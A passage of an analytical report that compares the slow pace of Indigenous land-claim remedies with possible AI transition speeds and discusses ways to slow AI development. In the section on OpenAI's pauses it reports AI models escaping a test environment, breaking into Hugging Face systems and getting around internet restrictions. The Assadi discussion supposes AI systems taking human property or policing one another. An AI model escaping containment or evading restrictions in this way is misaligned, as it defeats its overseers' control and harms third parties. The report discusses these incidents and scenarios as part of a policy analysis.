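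That September a Toronto lawyer, Royce McCuaig, asked the department what the law covered. *An Unwarranted Restraint* (Swiffen, Cherry et al., 2026) traces the answer through the archives. The deputy minister of justice decided that the law covered every preparatory step, including gathering evidence, although one of his staff had pointed out that "prosecuting" a claim normally meant starting a court case. Anyone seeking permission had to show the department their legal grounds and documents, so officials would learn of a case before anyone could file it. The department could refuse permission without giving a reason, and nobody could appeal.

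Officials rarely had to enforce the ban in court. Swiffen and colleagues have found only two cases in which officials laid charges, and one conviction. In 1935 the department's secretary worried that a judge might see the section as "an unwarranted restraint upon the Indians". But officials could use the ban to justify surveillance and intimidation. In 1943 they investigated Jules Sioui, a Wendat leader who was raising money for political travel. They concluded that he had not broken the law but still tried to discredit him. The Allied Tribes had already dissolved, according to the Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs' page *Indian Act prohibits raising money or hiring lawyers to pursue land claims*.

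Parliament repealed the ban in 1951. It is hard to say how much sooner Indigenous peoples would have won without it. Canada's Supreme Court took until 1973, 22 years after the repeal, to accept that Aboriginal title could exist. A case in the 1930s might have failed anyway, since the Privy Council had ruled in 1889 that New South Wales had no settled law when the British arrived.

However, the ban probably did lasting damage to the evidence. In British Columbia, some people who remembered the early years of settlement must have died between 1927 and 1951, when recording their testimony for a claim required the government's permission. By contrast, the tribunal that heard the Ngāi Tahu claim could use testimony that a commission had recorded a century earlier.

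Legislatures used statutes to end both the 24-year ban and the rules that kept the Lakota and Ngāi Tahu out of court, and they could have done so sooner. Three possible reasons they took so long to change their minds are that Indigenous populations were too small to press them, that Indigenous peoples had too few lawyers, and that voters were indifferent or hostile.

### Recovery from the population low of 1900

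A group with few survivors has fewer people who can organise, give evidence or vote. The Native population of the United States was lowest around 1900. *Trends Among American Indians in the United States* (Thornton, 2001) gives the census figures, which include Alaska Natives.

| Year | Native population |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 237,000 |
| 1930 | 362,000 |
| 1950 | 377,000 |
| 1970 | 827,000 |
| 1990 | 1,959,000 |

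Twentieth-century estimates of the Native population in the area of the present United States before Europeans arrived range from 720,000 to more than 5 million. Most scholars now think the early, low estimates were wrong. The highest estimate in this range is Thornton's. If he is right, the Native population in 1990 was still less than two-fifths of what it had once been.

The census also overstates the recovery. Death rates fell and birth rates rose, but many people who had not previously called themselves Indian on the census also began to do so. They accounted for about 25 percent of the growth in the 1960s, 60 percent in the 1970s and 35 percent in the 1980s, or a little under half of the growth between 1960 and 1990. Without them, the population would still have grown nearly sixfold since 1900.

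More recent figures are even harder to compare. In 2020, 3.7 million people identified as American Indian or Alaska Native alone, and 9.7 million did so alone or with another race, according to Indian Country Today. The larger figure had risen 86.5 percent in ten years, far faster than births could explain. Nauman reports that census officials credited better methods for much of the increase among multiracial people. The Washington Post (2023) found that people with roots outside the United States make up more than 20 percent of those who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native alone, and that the number claiming a fully Aztec background had grown nearly twentyfold since 2010.

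No government could have made the population recover within a few years, but the legal claims did not depend on that recovery. Congress let California's tribes sue in 1928, when the national Native population was still close to its low point, and the Meriam won their case when they numbered about 1,000 at most.

Population size probably mattered more for protest movements, but part of the population growth was a result of those movements. Thornton notes that scholars generally attribute the change in how people identified themselves to the political mobilisation of the 1960s and 1970s.

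### Training lawyers

Fewer than two dozen Indian lawyers were practising in the United States before 1967, according to Indian Country Today's *AILC program jumpstarted Indian lawyer boom*. Philip Deloria, who directed the American Indian Law Center, estimated that there were about 1,500 by 1993. Deloria (1994), in *The American Indian Law Center*, credits an eight-week summer course with much of the increase.

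Fred Hart, a visiting law professor at the University of New Mexico, designed the course to imitate the first months of law school. Experts in Indian education warned him to expect severe culture shock and to hire psychiatrists, social workers and anthropologists. He ignored them and asked what was keeping Indian students out. A major obstacle was that law schools selected applicants by grades, test scores and extracurricular activities, which penalised students from poor schools. Doing well on Hart's course gave students another way to show that they could succeed. The main obstacle after admission was money, so the programme also gave scholarships.

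Counts of Native lawyers are unreliable. The American Bar Association reports that law schools gave degrees to 2,497 Indian students between 1990 and 2000, while the census showed only 228 more Indian lawyers. Some applicants may have falsely claimed to be Native to gain an advantage. But the growth from two dozen Native lawyers to well over a thousand is too large for such errors to explain.

In Canada the obstacles were often legal. According to Canada's History's *A Lawyer Without a Ticket* (2015), Andrew Paull, a Squamish leader born in 1892, trained in law but refused to join the bar because he would have lost his Indigenous status. He worked as an unofficial lawyer instead. British Columbia required lawyers to be on the voters' list, barred Indigenous people from that list, and had no Indigenous lawyer until 1962, according to Eagle Valley News' *Vernon lawyers breaking down barriers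 to justice*.

A person can qualify as a lawyer about seven years after leaving school, so a people could have had its first advocates well within a decade. Building a whole profession takes longer; the growth Deloria describes took 26 years. Governments and law schools could have started that growth much earlier by changing their rules.

Indigenous peoples could also bring claims by hiring outsiders, as the Meriam did, but the shortage left them dependent on people they could not easily supervise. The Lakota, for example, spent four years repairing the damage from their former lawyer's inadequate record.

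### How fast public opinion changes

Opinion can change because people change their minds, which can happen quickly, or because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Researchers call the second process cohort replacement, and it takes decades whatever anyone does.

Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, separated the effect of people changing their minds from the effect of younger generations replacing older ones. They used 39,772 responses to the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of Americans. The share of respondents who said that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 percent in 1973 to 58.3 percent in 2018.

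The researchers estimated how much acceptance rose from one survey to the next among people born in the same year, and how much it differed between people born in different years. They multiplied the first estimate by the 45 years of the study to get the change within cohorts. They multiplied the second by the difference in average birth year between the 1973 and 2018 respondents to get the effect of younger cohorts replacing older ones. Change within cohorts accounted for 57.9 percent of the total and replacement for 37.0 percent. The straight-line method leaves the remaining 5.1 percent unexplained.

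The balance changed over time.

| Period | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 to 1991 | −4.6 points | +4.8 points |
| 1991 to 2002 | +9.6 points | +4.9 points |
| 2002 to 2018 | +21.0 points | +8.2 points |

Before 1991, younger Americans were more accepting than the people they replaced, but each cohort became less accepting over time, so the overall figure barely moved. After 2002, changes within cohorts raised acceptance by about 1.3 points a year, and the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones added about 0.5. At that rate, replacement alone would have taken about 70 years to raise acceptance from 13.6 percent, its 1990 level, to 50 percent.

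The method cannot separate the effect of growing older from the effect of living through particular events, and some of what it counts as replacement may also be an effect of age. Controlling for changes such as rising education reduced the estimated effect of replacement by almost half but hardly changed the effect within cohorts.

Opinion on most subjects probably changes more slowly. Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, finds that attitudes to gay rights changed unusually far and fast. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions on many subjects, using surveys that interviewed the same people three times, about two years apart.

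If a woman changes her mind for good between her first and second interviews, her third answer should resemble her second more than her first. If her opinion is settled and her answers only fluctuate, her first answer should predict her third about as well as her second does. Vaisey and Kiley compared these patterns in 536 sets of answers. The settled-opinion pattern fitted better in 71 percent of the sets and the lasting-change pattern in 16 percent, with the rest inconclusive. Only three questions, all about behaviour, showed lasting change in every panel: reading newspapers, keeping a gun at home and going to bars.

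Four years is a short time to look for changes of mind, and people may hold a settled opinion until a major event disturbs it. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used six long-running panels and found that people change lastingly as they age, though the changes are small compared with the stable differences between people.

Opinions on subjects that people find hard to discuss may change more through younger generations replacing older ones. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, studied 56 questions in eight countries, including Australia, Canada and the United States, between 1981 and 2020. They asked 802 people how difficult their compatriots would find each question to discuss. They then compared a model that explained answers by birth year alone with one in which each cohort's answers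 could also change over time. The birth-year model did relatively better on the harder subjects, but the effect was modest.

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey also concluded that replacement explained most of the change in attitudes to homosexuality. This seems to contradict Kranjac and Wagmiller because the two studies measure different things. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey measured how much of the variation in individual answers birth year could account for, and that share can be high even when many people change their minds. In one of their invented examples, the share was 72 percent even though every cohort's opinion moved substantially. Kranjac and Wagmiller's decomposition is more useful for the question of speed because it measures the change itself.

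None of these studies asked about Indigenous land rights, but if opinion on land behaves like opinion on most subjects, it could easily take a generation or more to change. Even acceptance of same-sex relationships, which grew exceptionally fast, took about 25 years to rise from 13.6 percent to roughly half. Delay caused by public opinion is therefore the hardest kind to shorten, though a dramatic event might do it.

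But a claim does not always need the support of most of the public. Six judges decided Mabo. The Yolngu's barrister chose not to appeal in 1971 because of who was then on the High Court. A few retirements can change the majority on a court of seven much faster than deaths and births change an electorate. A remedy won in court may be less secure if voters remain opposed.

### Deadlines, backlogs and approvals

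Once a claim is before a body that can grant it, procedure partly determines how long it takes. Between 1994 and 2011, Australian native title claims took an average of six years and three months when the parties reached agreement and seven years when they went to court, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *An evolving system of dispute resolution* (2015). These averages understate the wait for some claimants because they don't account for the many who withdrew their claims and filed them again.

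In 2010 the Federal Court began managing the claims more closely. Judges set timetables for evidence, heard some witnesses early, and had expert witnesses meet without lawyers to narrow their disagreements. The number of claims decided rose from 13 in 2010 to 46 in 2012. The Cape York Land Council welcomed the changes. The North Queensland Land Council objected that short deadlines disadvantaged groups that earlier governments had split up and moved apart, since these groups needed longer to prepare.

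Canada resolved specific claims faster by giving First Nations an alternative to negotiation. These claims mostly concern broken treaty promises and mishandled land or money. Before 2007, the government took an average of 13 years to resolve one, and new claims arrived twice as fast as it dealt with them (Auditor General of Canada, 2016). A new law then let a First Nation go to a tribunal if negotiations lasted more than three years. In September 2017, an official put the average at five years, but he warned that the figure needed context, and some of the claims dated back to the nineteenth century (openparliament.ca, 2017).

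Canadian treaty negotiations are slower, averaging about 15 years, according to AANDC's *Review of the Negotiation of Comprehensive Land Claims and Self-Government Agreements*. AANDC was the federal department in charge, and its own reviewers found that getting government mandates and approvals added significantly to the time. Its successor, CIRNAC, was running about 180 sets of talks by 2025. In CIRNAC's *Audit of the Negotiation of Treaties, Self-Government Agreements and Other Constructive Arrangements* (2025), auditors blamed some delays on staff who understood their roles differently from region to region, and found that the department had no reliable way to pass on knowledge when negotiators left. Until 2018, Indigenous groups had to repay the money they borrowed to negotiate, which made long talks harder to sustain.

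In New South Wales, the problem is a backlog of land claims. The state's Aboriginal Land Council has lodged its 60,000th claim and cites reviews that put the average wait at 15 to 20 years, according to the National Indigenous Times' *NSW Aboriginal Land Council marks 60,000th land claim*. More staff could shorten a wait like this without removing any step that makes the process fair.

Some proceedings have been much shorter. The Wongi people of Western Australia won recognition four years after applying. But most of the area had been part of a claim filed in 1999, which a court dismissed in 2007 after a long trial, and one elder told SBS that they had been fighting for about 25 years. The Payarri traditional owners, also in Western Australia, reached agreement with the state after three decades of work, including just over three years of negotiation (Spatial Source's *WA native title claim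 secured after 30 years* (2025)). With a willing government and good evidence, a claim can apparently succeed in three or four years. It is less clear how long it would take to assemble that evidence from nothing.

### How much change would a ten-year case span?

The following calculation, original to this report, relates the length of these proceedings to the speed of an AI transition. If a proceeding lasts *T* calendar years and technical change speeds up by a factor of *s*, the proceeding spans as much technical change as would have taken *s* × *T* years at the earlier rate.

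MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a speed-up factor of more than ten. If *s* = 10, a ten-year court case would span a century's worth of change. It would be as if the Meriam had filed their claim in 1892, before the first aeroplane, and received judgment in 1992.

| Proceeding | Length (*T*) | Technical change at *s* = 10 | Would it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wongi, later claim | 4 years | 40 years | In a ten- or thirty-year transition |
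| Average Australian claim settled by agreement | 6¼ years | About 63 years | In a ten- or thirty-year transition |
| Mabo | 10 years | 100 years | In thirty years, or in ten if filed on the first day |
| Ngāi Tahu | 12 years | 120 years | In thirty years |
| First California claim | 15 years | 150 years | In thirty years |
| Black Hills, lower figure | 30 years | 300 years | In thirty years, if filed on the first day |

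None of these proceedings would fit into a transition of one or three years, though the Payarri negotiation would overrun three years only slightly. Most of those that would fit into a thirty-year transition no longer do once the waiting time is added. Even by the more generous count of its waiting time, the first California claim took 39 years from the publication of the treaties to judgment.

Whether a proceeding fits into a transition depends only on its length in calendar years. The speed-up factor, *s*, indicates how much the world might have changed by the time the result arrives. This factor would probably be lower for a thirty-year transition than for a three-year one. Even at *s* = 3, the ten years of Mabo would contain 30 years' worth of change, which is enough to make a ruling about a particular technology obsolete.

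The calculation assumes that AI would not speed up the proceedings. AI could draft arguments, search archives and compare thousands of pages of testimony, but witnesses would still need time to speak and communities time to agree. In Mabo, gathering and hearing evidence took nearly five years. If every other stage had taken a tenth of the time, the case would still have lasted a little over five years. Some of the time spent on evidence was avoidable, since Queensland prolonged that stage. But a government or company fighting a claim could also use AI to produce more objections, and a judge would have to consider each one.

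Technical change also doesn't measure loss of power. People might lose no standing during a century's worth of new medicines and materials, or lose a great deal in a year when little else changed. And the factor would vary during a transition, so a case filed early, before AI had sped up much research, would span less change than the formula gives.

The calculation also leaves out temporary protection. During the Ngāi Tahu dispute, court orders stopped the Crown from selling assets. A similar order can preserve what is at stake while a slower case continues, but only if the other side obeys it. A remedy therefore does not always have to be finished before the transition is.

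### What remains of premises 2 and 3

Premise 2, that remedies took generations, is true of most of these histories when measured from first protest to final result, but most of the proceedings themselves did not last generations. The quickest successful ones in the five histories took about a decade, and later claims that could rely on settled law sometimes took half as long.

Premise 3, that nobody can make remedies much faster, is false for the time governments spent refusing to hear claims. It is more plausible for changes in public opinion, and somewhat plausible for collecting evidence and reaching agreement. No source gives a minimum time for those last two tasks, but the fastest claims suggest that they take several years even under good conditions.

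If a transition takes one to three years, that weaker version of premise 3 is enough for the argument from speed, even though the earlier waiting was avoidable. In a ten-year transition, people would need a forum with real power at or near the start. A thirty-year transition would leave time for a case like Mabo, but not for a refusal as long as the one Ngāi Tahu faced.

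## How humanity's position differs from that of colonised peoples

At the start of an AI transition, people in most democracies would already have forums with real power. A citizen of New Zealand today can vote, own property and sue, whereas Ngāi Tahu waited 136 years for a tribunal that could hear their claim. This difference is the most obvious reason to doubt that colonial history is a good guide to AI. Other reasons are that AI might speed up the courts, people might slow down AI, and speed may never have been the main problem for Indigenous peoples.

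### Defending standing that people still hold

Most of the times measured so far are for recovering something lost, and defending something still held can be much quicker. Queensland tried to abolish the Meriam's rights in 1985, but a 1975 federal law was already in force, and the High Court used it to block the state in 1988. Ngāi Tahu won court orders that stopped the Crown from selling assets during their dispute. People who still have their standing can use protections like these immediately.

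But many Indigenous nations also began with power and treaties. In 1840 Ngāi Tahu owned most of the South Island and far outnumbered the settlers there. The Lakota had just fought off the United States army when they signed the treaty of 1868. The treaty was supposed to give them a veto over land sales, but they lost the Black Hills nine years later.

The Cherokee, who lived in Georgia and neighbouring states, had unusually good legal defences. They had been signing treaties with the United States since 1785, they adopted a written constitution in 1827, and they hired a former attorney general to argue their case. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, with a House vote of 102 to 97. Two years later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land.

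Georgia ignored the Supreme Court's 1832 ruling in favour of the Cherokee, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it. In December 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without their government's authority, signed a treaty giving up the land. The army expelled most of the nation in 1838, and thousands died. The ruling came six years before the expulsion, so the Cherokee did not lose their homes because the court was too slow.

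The objection is still partly right. The Cherokee had no vote in Congress or in Georgia's legislature, and Georgia barred them from testifying against white people in court. Settlers made the law, judged cases under it and decided whether to enforce it, and many of them wanted Cherokee land. At the start of an AI transition, humans make the law, judge cases and decide on enforcement. AI systems have no votes and no legal right to own property, and they run on machines that people can switch off. No Indigenous nation had that much control over the settlers who dispossessed it.

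Humans could therefore lose their standing only if they first gave up this control or failed to use it. Either might happen, because humans do not act as one party. The Cherokee who signed the 1835 removal treaty mostly thought removal was inevitable and wanted the best terms available. Officials could reason the same way about handing decisions to AI. A company that owned the AI might also gain even if most people lost.

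Defence also has an earlier deadline than recovery, because it has to begin while courts can still enforce their orders. People have to notice the danger by then, and in the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, voters might notice too late.

### Would AI systems respect human property?

Humans might not need to defend their property if AI systems had their own reasons to leave it alone. *The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, argues that they would if people let them own property too. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. He does not think today's systems should have property rights. His argument is about future systems with lasting goals, which could earn wages, make contracts and hold shares or land.

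Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth about a trillion dollars. The other states could amend the constitution and take it, and Alaskans could not win a war to stop them. Assadi thinks they don't, mainly because everyone else would wonder whose property would be taken next, people would stop investing, and the whole economy would suffer. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent after the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories in Russia.

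The argument holds even if AI systems do not need human workers. Suppose people live entirely on rents and dividends, and the economy contains weaker and stronger AI systems, all with savings. If the stronger systems robbed humans for being useless, the weaker ones could expect the same treatment once newer models made them obsolete. The weaker systems would therefore have a reason to protect human property in order to protect their own.

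Settler economies are a hard test for this claim. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand took Indigenous land on a vast scale while keeping settlers' property secure, and their economies did not collapse. In 1858, 22 years after the first colonists arrived, South Australia introduced a public register that guaranteed owners' title to land the colonists had not bought from its Aboriginal owners. Governments around the world later copied the register.

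Taking land from Indians even helped make settlers' ownership of it secure. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the United States Supreme Court held that Indians had a right to occupy their land but could sell it only to the government. Settlers who later bought land from the government did not have to worry about a rival buyer with a deed from a tribe. Georgia went further in 1832 and distributed Cherokee land to its citizens by lottery while the Cherokee were still living on it, which gave thousands of winners a personal interest in removing them.

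The law separated settlers from the people losing their land, so settlers did not fear that they would be next. A white farmer in Georgia knew that the law would never class him as a Cherokee. If AI systems came to see humans as a separate group in the same way, they could take human property without making other AI systems fear that they would be next.

Assadi argues that Jackson's policy was irrational even for the United States. Thomas Jefferson had earlier wanted tribes to adopt European farming, so that they would need much less land and could give up the rest. Assadi thinks this was working with the Cherokee until Jackson broke the country's promises, which gave other tribes good reason to fight instead of negotiating.

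Georgia's settlers, who pushed for removal, got the land, while federal taxpayers and soldiers bore much of the burden of the costly later wars. An action can be irrational for a country and still benefit the group that carries it out. Assadi describes Jefferson's alternative as a semi-coerced sale that might have left tribes with about a tenth of their land, and he told the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, that it was economically rational. Humans who kept a tenth of their property under such a policy would escape total expropriation but still lose most of what they owned.

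Assadi's other answer is stronger. He argues that AI systems would have more reason than settlers to worry about the precedent, because an AI system can become obsolete but a settler could not become Indigenous. Filan replied that AI systems might agree to cut out only those who produce nothing, and that an AI might expect upgrades to keep it useful. Assadi asked why humans could not have upgrades too, though he does not rely on that possibility.

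Filan also worried that if one AI took human property, the others would have less reason to hold back. Even if each AI had only a 0.5 percent chance of starting, there would be about a 39 percent chance that at least one of a hundred would, if they decided independently. Assadi suggested that AI systems could police each other, as the United States could and should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land, but chose not to.

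Assadi finds Tasmania, which British colonists began to settle in 1803, the most worrying case. He attributes the almost complete dispossession there to an enormous technological gap, the lack of a shared legal system, and the absence of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The last point is doubtful, because between 1830 and 1834 a colonial agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the remaining groups to surrender, partly with promises the government did not keep. Assadi also writes that the survivors gradually died out, but many Aboriginal people in Tasmania today trace their descent to women who had lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

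A shared legal system probably offers some protection, as he argues, but the Cherokee lost their land despite having treaties and a favourable Supreme Court ruling. Ngāi Tahu also lost most of their land, which the Crown acquired through deeds under its own law.

Assadi accepts that his proposal would help least if one AI, or a tightly coordinated group, quickly surpassed everyone else, because that AI or group would not need the existing economy. Rapid improvement driven by software alone would require each doubling of research effort to more than double the efficiency of AI software. On past evidence, he thinks this condition is about as likely as not to hold, but he puts the chance of such rapid improvement at 5 to 10 percent because there would be no time to make more chips or collect new data from the world. He published this estimate by early January 2026, before METR estimated that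 progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed.

His argument therefore gives some reason for optimism about a slow transition with many different AI systems. He expects the protection to be weakest in a transition of one to three years, when people would need it most.

### Can AI speed up the remedies?

If AI speeds up science, it could also speed up legal work. Courts, governments and researchers have measured some large savings, mostly on tasks that involve reading.

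The example closest to a land claim comes from Santa Clara County in California, which had to find old deeds that barred non-white people from buying homes. Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, used a language model to search 5.2 million deed records. They estimated that it saved about 86,500 hours of reading, more than forty years of full-time work for one person. A similar tool could greatly help a people trying to trace thousands of colonial land grants.

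Other results are similar. Brazil's Supreme Court reported that its Victor program took five seconds to sort the documents in an appeal, which took staff 44 minutes. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which law students using an AI reasoning model were 34 to 140 percent more productive on most of their assignments. In 2025, the British government used a program called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The program took about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking its work.

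AI can also help people agree, at least in experiments. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), small groups in Britain discussed divisive political questions, and an AI system drafted statements meant to express the views each group shared. Participants preferred these to statements by human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups became less divided.

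None of these results comes from an Indigenous land claim, and doing some tasks faster does not shorten the whole case by the same proportion. If AI had halved the time spent preparing the Cowichan case and writing the judgment, the trial would still have taken just over four years, and the case would have lasted nearly eight years instead of more than eleven. To save much more time, the court would have had to hear fewer witnesses or give the six defendants less chance to question them.

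Reaching agreement can also take longer than drafting a good statement. States spent eleven years arguing over the UN declaration, for example, mostly about land and self-government rather than wording. A people deciding whether to accept a settlement needs time to meet, consult its elders and vote. If its leaders skipped those steps to keep up with AI, its members could reasonably say they had never consented.

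The other side would have the same AI tools, or better ones, so it is unclear who would gain more. A claimant who could never have afforded a team of historians might benefit more from cheap research than a government that already employed one. But a party with more computing power could produce more evidence and objections, and a legislature could use AI to draft a repeal as easily as lawyers could use it to oppose one.

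In a dispute with an AI company, people might have to prepare their case with a system made by the company or one of its partners. Canadian claimants were in a comparable position between 1927 and 1951, when they had to show their evidence to the department they wanted to sue. Independent tools would reduce this problem, but people would have to secure access to them before a dispute arose.

### Slowing the race

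Forecasts of very fast transitions assume that nobody slows AI development on purpose. If people can choose the pace, they could leave time for remedies. Britain tried to slow colonial settlement in 1763, and AI companies and researchers have recently tried or proposed ways to slow AI.

In 1763, Britain had just won a long war against France for control of eastern North America when Indigenous nations around the Great Lakes and in the Ohio Valley, including the followers of the Odawa leader Pontiac, captured eight British forts. The government wanted to avoid the expense of more frontier wars, so in October King George III issued a proclamation that banned settlement west of the Appalachian Mountains "for the present". Colonists already living there had to leave, and only the Crown could buy land from Indigenous nations.

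Britain had fewer than 10,000 soldiers for the whole of North America, far too few to guard the mountains. In 1767 troops drove settlers away from Redstone Creek, in what is now Pennsylvania, but the settlers soon came back. The next year Pennsylvania threatened to execute people who refused to leave, but many stayed.

The colonists also expected the ban to end. In 1767 George Washington privately called it "a temporary expedient to quiet the Minds of the Indians" and asked a surveyor to find good land for him beyond the line. He warned that anyone who neglected the opportunity would never regain it. Colonists who obeyed the ban would therefore lose the best land to less scrupulous rivals.

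The 1763 line lasted five years on paper before British officials moved it themselves. In 1768 Britain bought a huge area south of the Ohio River from the Haudenosaunee, although the Shawnee and others hunted there and had not agreed to the sale. Parliament's attempts to make colonists pay for the army helped turn them against Britain, and in 1772 the army gave up Fort Pitt, its main post in the region. Independence ended Britain's authority over the land in 1783.

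The proclamation did partly succeed. Its rule that only the Crown could buy Indigenous land far outlasted the barrier and remained part of Canadian law, and Canada's constitution of 1982 protects rights that the proclamation recognised.

#### OpenAI's two pauses

An AI company has more control over its own training than Britain had over its settlers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

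The company used the time to improve its security and monitoring. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work. On 7 August, it also found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks.

The competition continued. Days earlier, Anthropic had maintained that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to check that a model was safe. OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September. By then its chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears,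 pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

On 20 September an AI agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. ChatGPT stayed online throughout. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that monitoring software raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and that Anthropic, after security incidents of its own, had suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work.

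At least one leading company can stop its most advanced work within days, and its rivals may slow down too. But OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if they had halted all progress at the company, they would have delayed it by less than a quarter of the time METR's time horizon takes to double, which is about 3.6 months.

They were also meant to fix particular safety problems, so their length does not show how long a company could hold back if it tried. People at these companies doubt that one company could do so for long. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the United States government to help build the tools to slow AI if necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories acknowledged that no lab could realistically drop out of the race alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

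In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called on 30 November for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. They have not yet specified the first threshold, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out, so nobody can tell how much the proposal would slow developers down.

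#### A ten-year delay

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much longer slowdown, called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan is a recommendation, not a forecast.

Each country would declare its large data centres and let the other check how it used them. They would ban rapid, AI-driven improvement of AI, and companies would publish their research on training. Development would pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts, while researchers worked on making more capable systems safe. Other companies and countries would have time to catch up, so that no one had a large lead.

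Plan A addresses the problem that Washington's letter illustrates. A country that expected the deal to collapse could stockpile chips during the delay and then race ahead. Under the plan, each side could disable or destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal began, which would reduce the advantage of cheating or waiting for the deal to end.

A ban on AI training would also be easier to police than a mountain range. Kokotajlo believes that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres, which are hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal, also relies on this concentration. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the size of training runs and track chips to verify compliance.

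But governments can detect a violation and still fail to respond. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring cannot give either country a reason to keep accepting a deal as technology, leaders and relative power change. British officials knew that settlers were crossing the mountains, but they had no way to make compliance worth more to the settlers than the land.

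China might also refuse a deal that left it permanently behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, therefore thinks the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get an agreement that binds both sides. Another difficulty is that two powers can reach an agreement that suits them at the expense of people who took no part in the negotiations, as in the Haudenosaunee sale of 1768.

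Diplomacy had only begun by late 2026. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November their leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before they met (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The people who wrote Plan A put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

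| | Proclamation of 1763 | OpenAI's pauses | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who slows the race | The British government | One company | The American and Chinese governments |
| Who has to comply | Settlers and land speculators | The company's own staff | Every developer with large data centres |
| Length | 5 years before Britain moved the line | 2 weeks, then 11 days | About 10 years, if it happens |
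| Main pressure to end it | Demand for land and the cost of troops | Competition from other labs | Changes in relative power, or distrust |

Slowing AI is technically easier than slowing settlement was, since a few organisations control the machines it requires. But the incentives are much the same, because anyone who holds back falls behind unless rivals hold back too. A delay long enough for a court case like Mabo would therefore almost certainly require an agreement between governments.

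### Time and bargaining power

Even a successful delay might not help, because several Indigenous peoples had plenty of time and lost their land anyway. The Mapuche kept their frontier with Spain for 220 years, then lost their territory to Chile over 22 years. Ngāi Tahu petitioned one commission after another for more than a century, and some commissions agreed with them, but they had no way to make parliament act.

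The peoples who kept more of their land usually had something that settlers or governments needed, or faced opponents who were weak or uninterested. The Senate rejected the first treaties with tribes in both Oregon and California, but only Oregon's tribes got new ones, because Oregon had too few settlers to take the land safely. The Meriam kept their islands largely because Queensland did not want the land.

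Colonised peoples could also lose bargaining power because of events elsewhere. Before 1763, nations around the Great Lakes could trade with the French if the British treated them badly, and each empire wanted them as allies. France's defeat removed that choice. The nations were no weaker militarily, but Britain no longer had to compete for their friendship.

On this view, the important question about AI is what bargaining power people would keep. If employers and governments no longer needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, extra years of petitions and court cases might achieve as little as they did for Ngāi Tahu before 1975. People who owned the machines could still bargain, but the rest would depend on officials continuing to respect their votes.

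There is also a good case against this view, because time can produce bargaining power. Indigenous organisations needed decades to build the cross-border alliances that their hearings at the UN depended on. Aboriginal Victorians used the years before their treaty to set up an elected assembly, but had too little time to win over the opposition, which now plans to repeal the treaty. Among the nations that lost the bison rapidly, those that already knew how to farm recovered most of the long-run income loss. Such skills take years to acquire, and a people under sudden pressure may not have those years.

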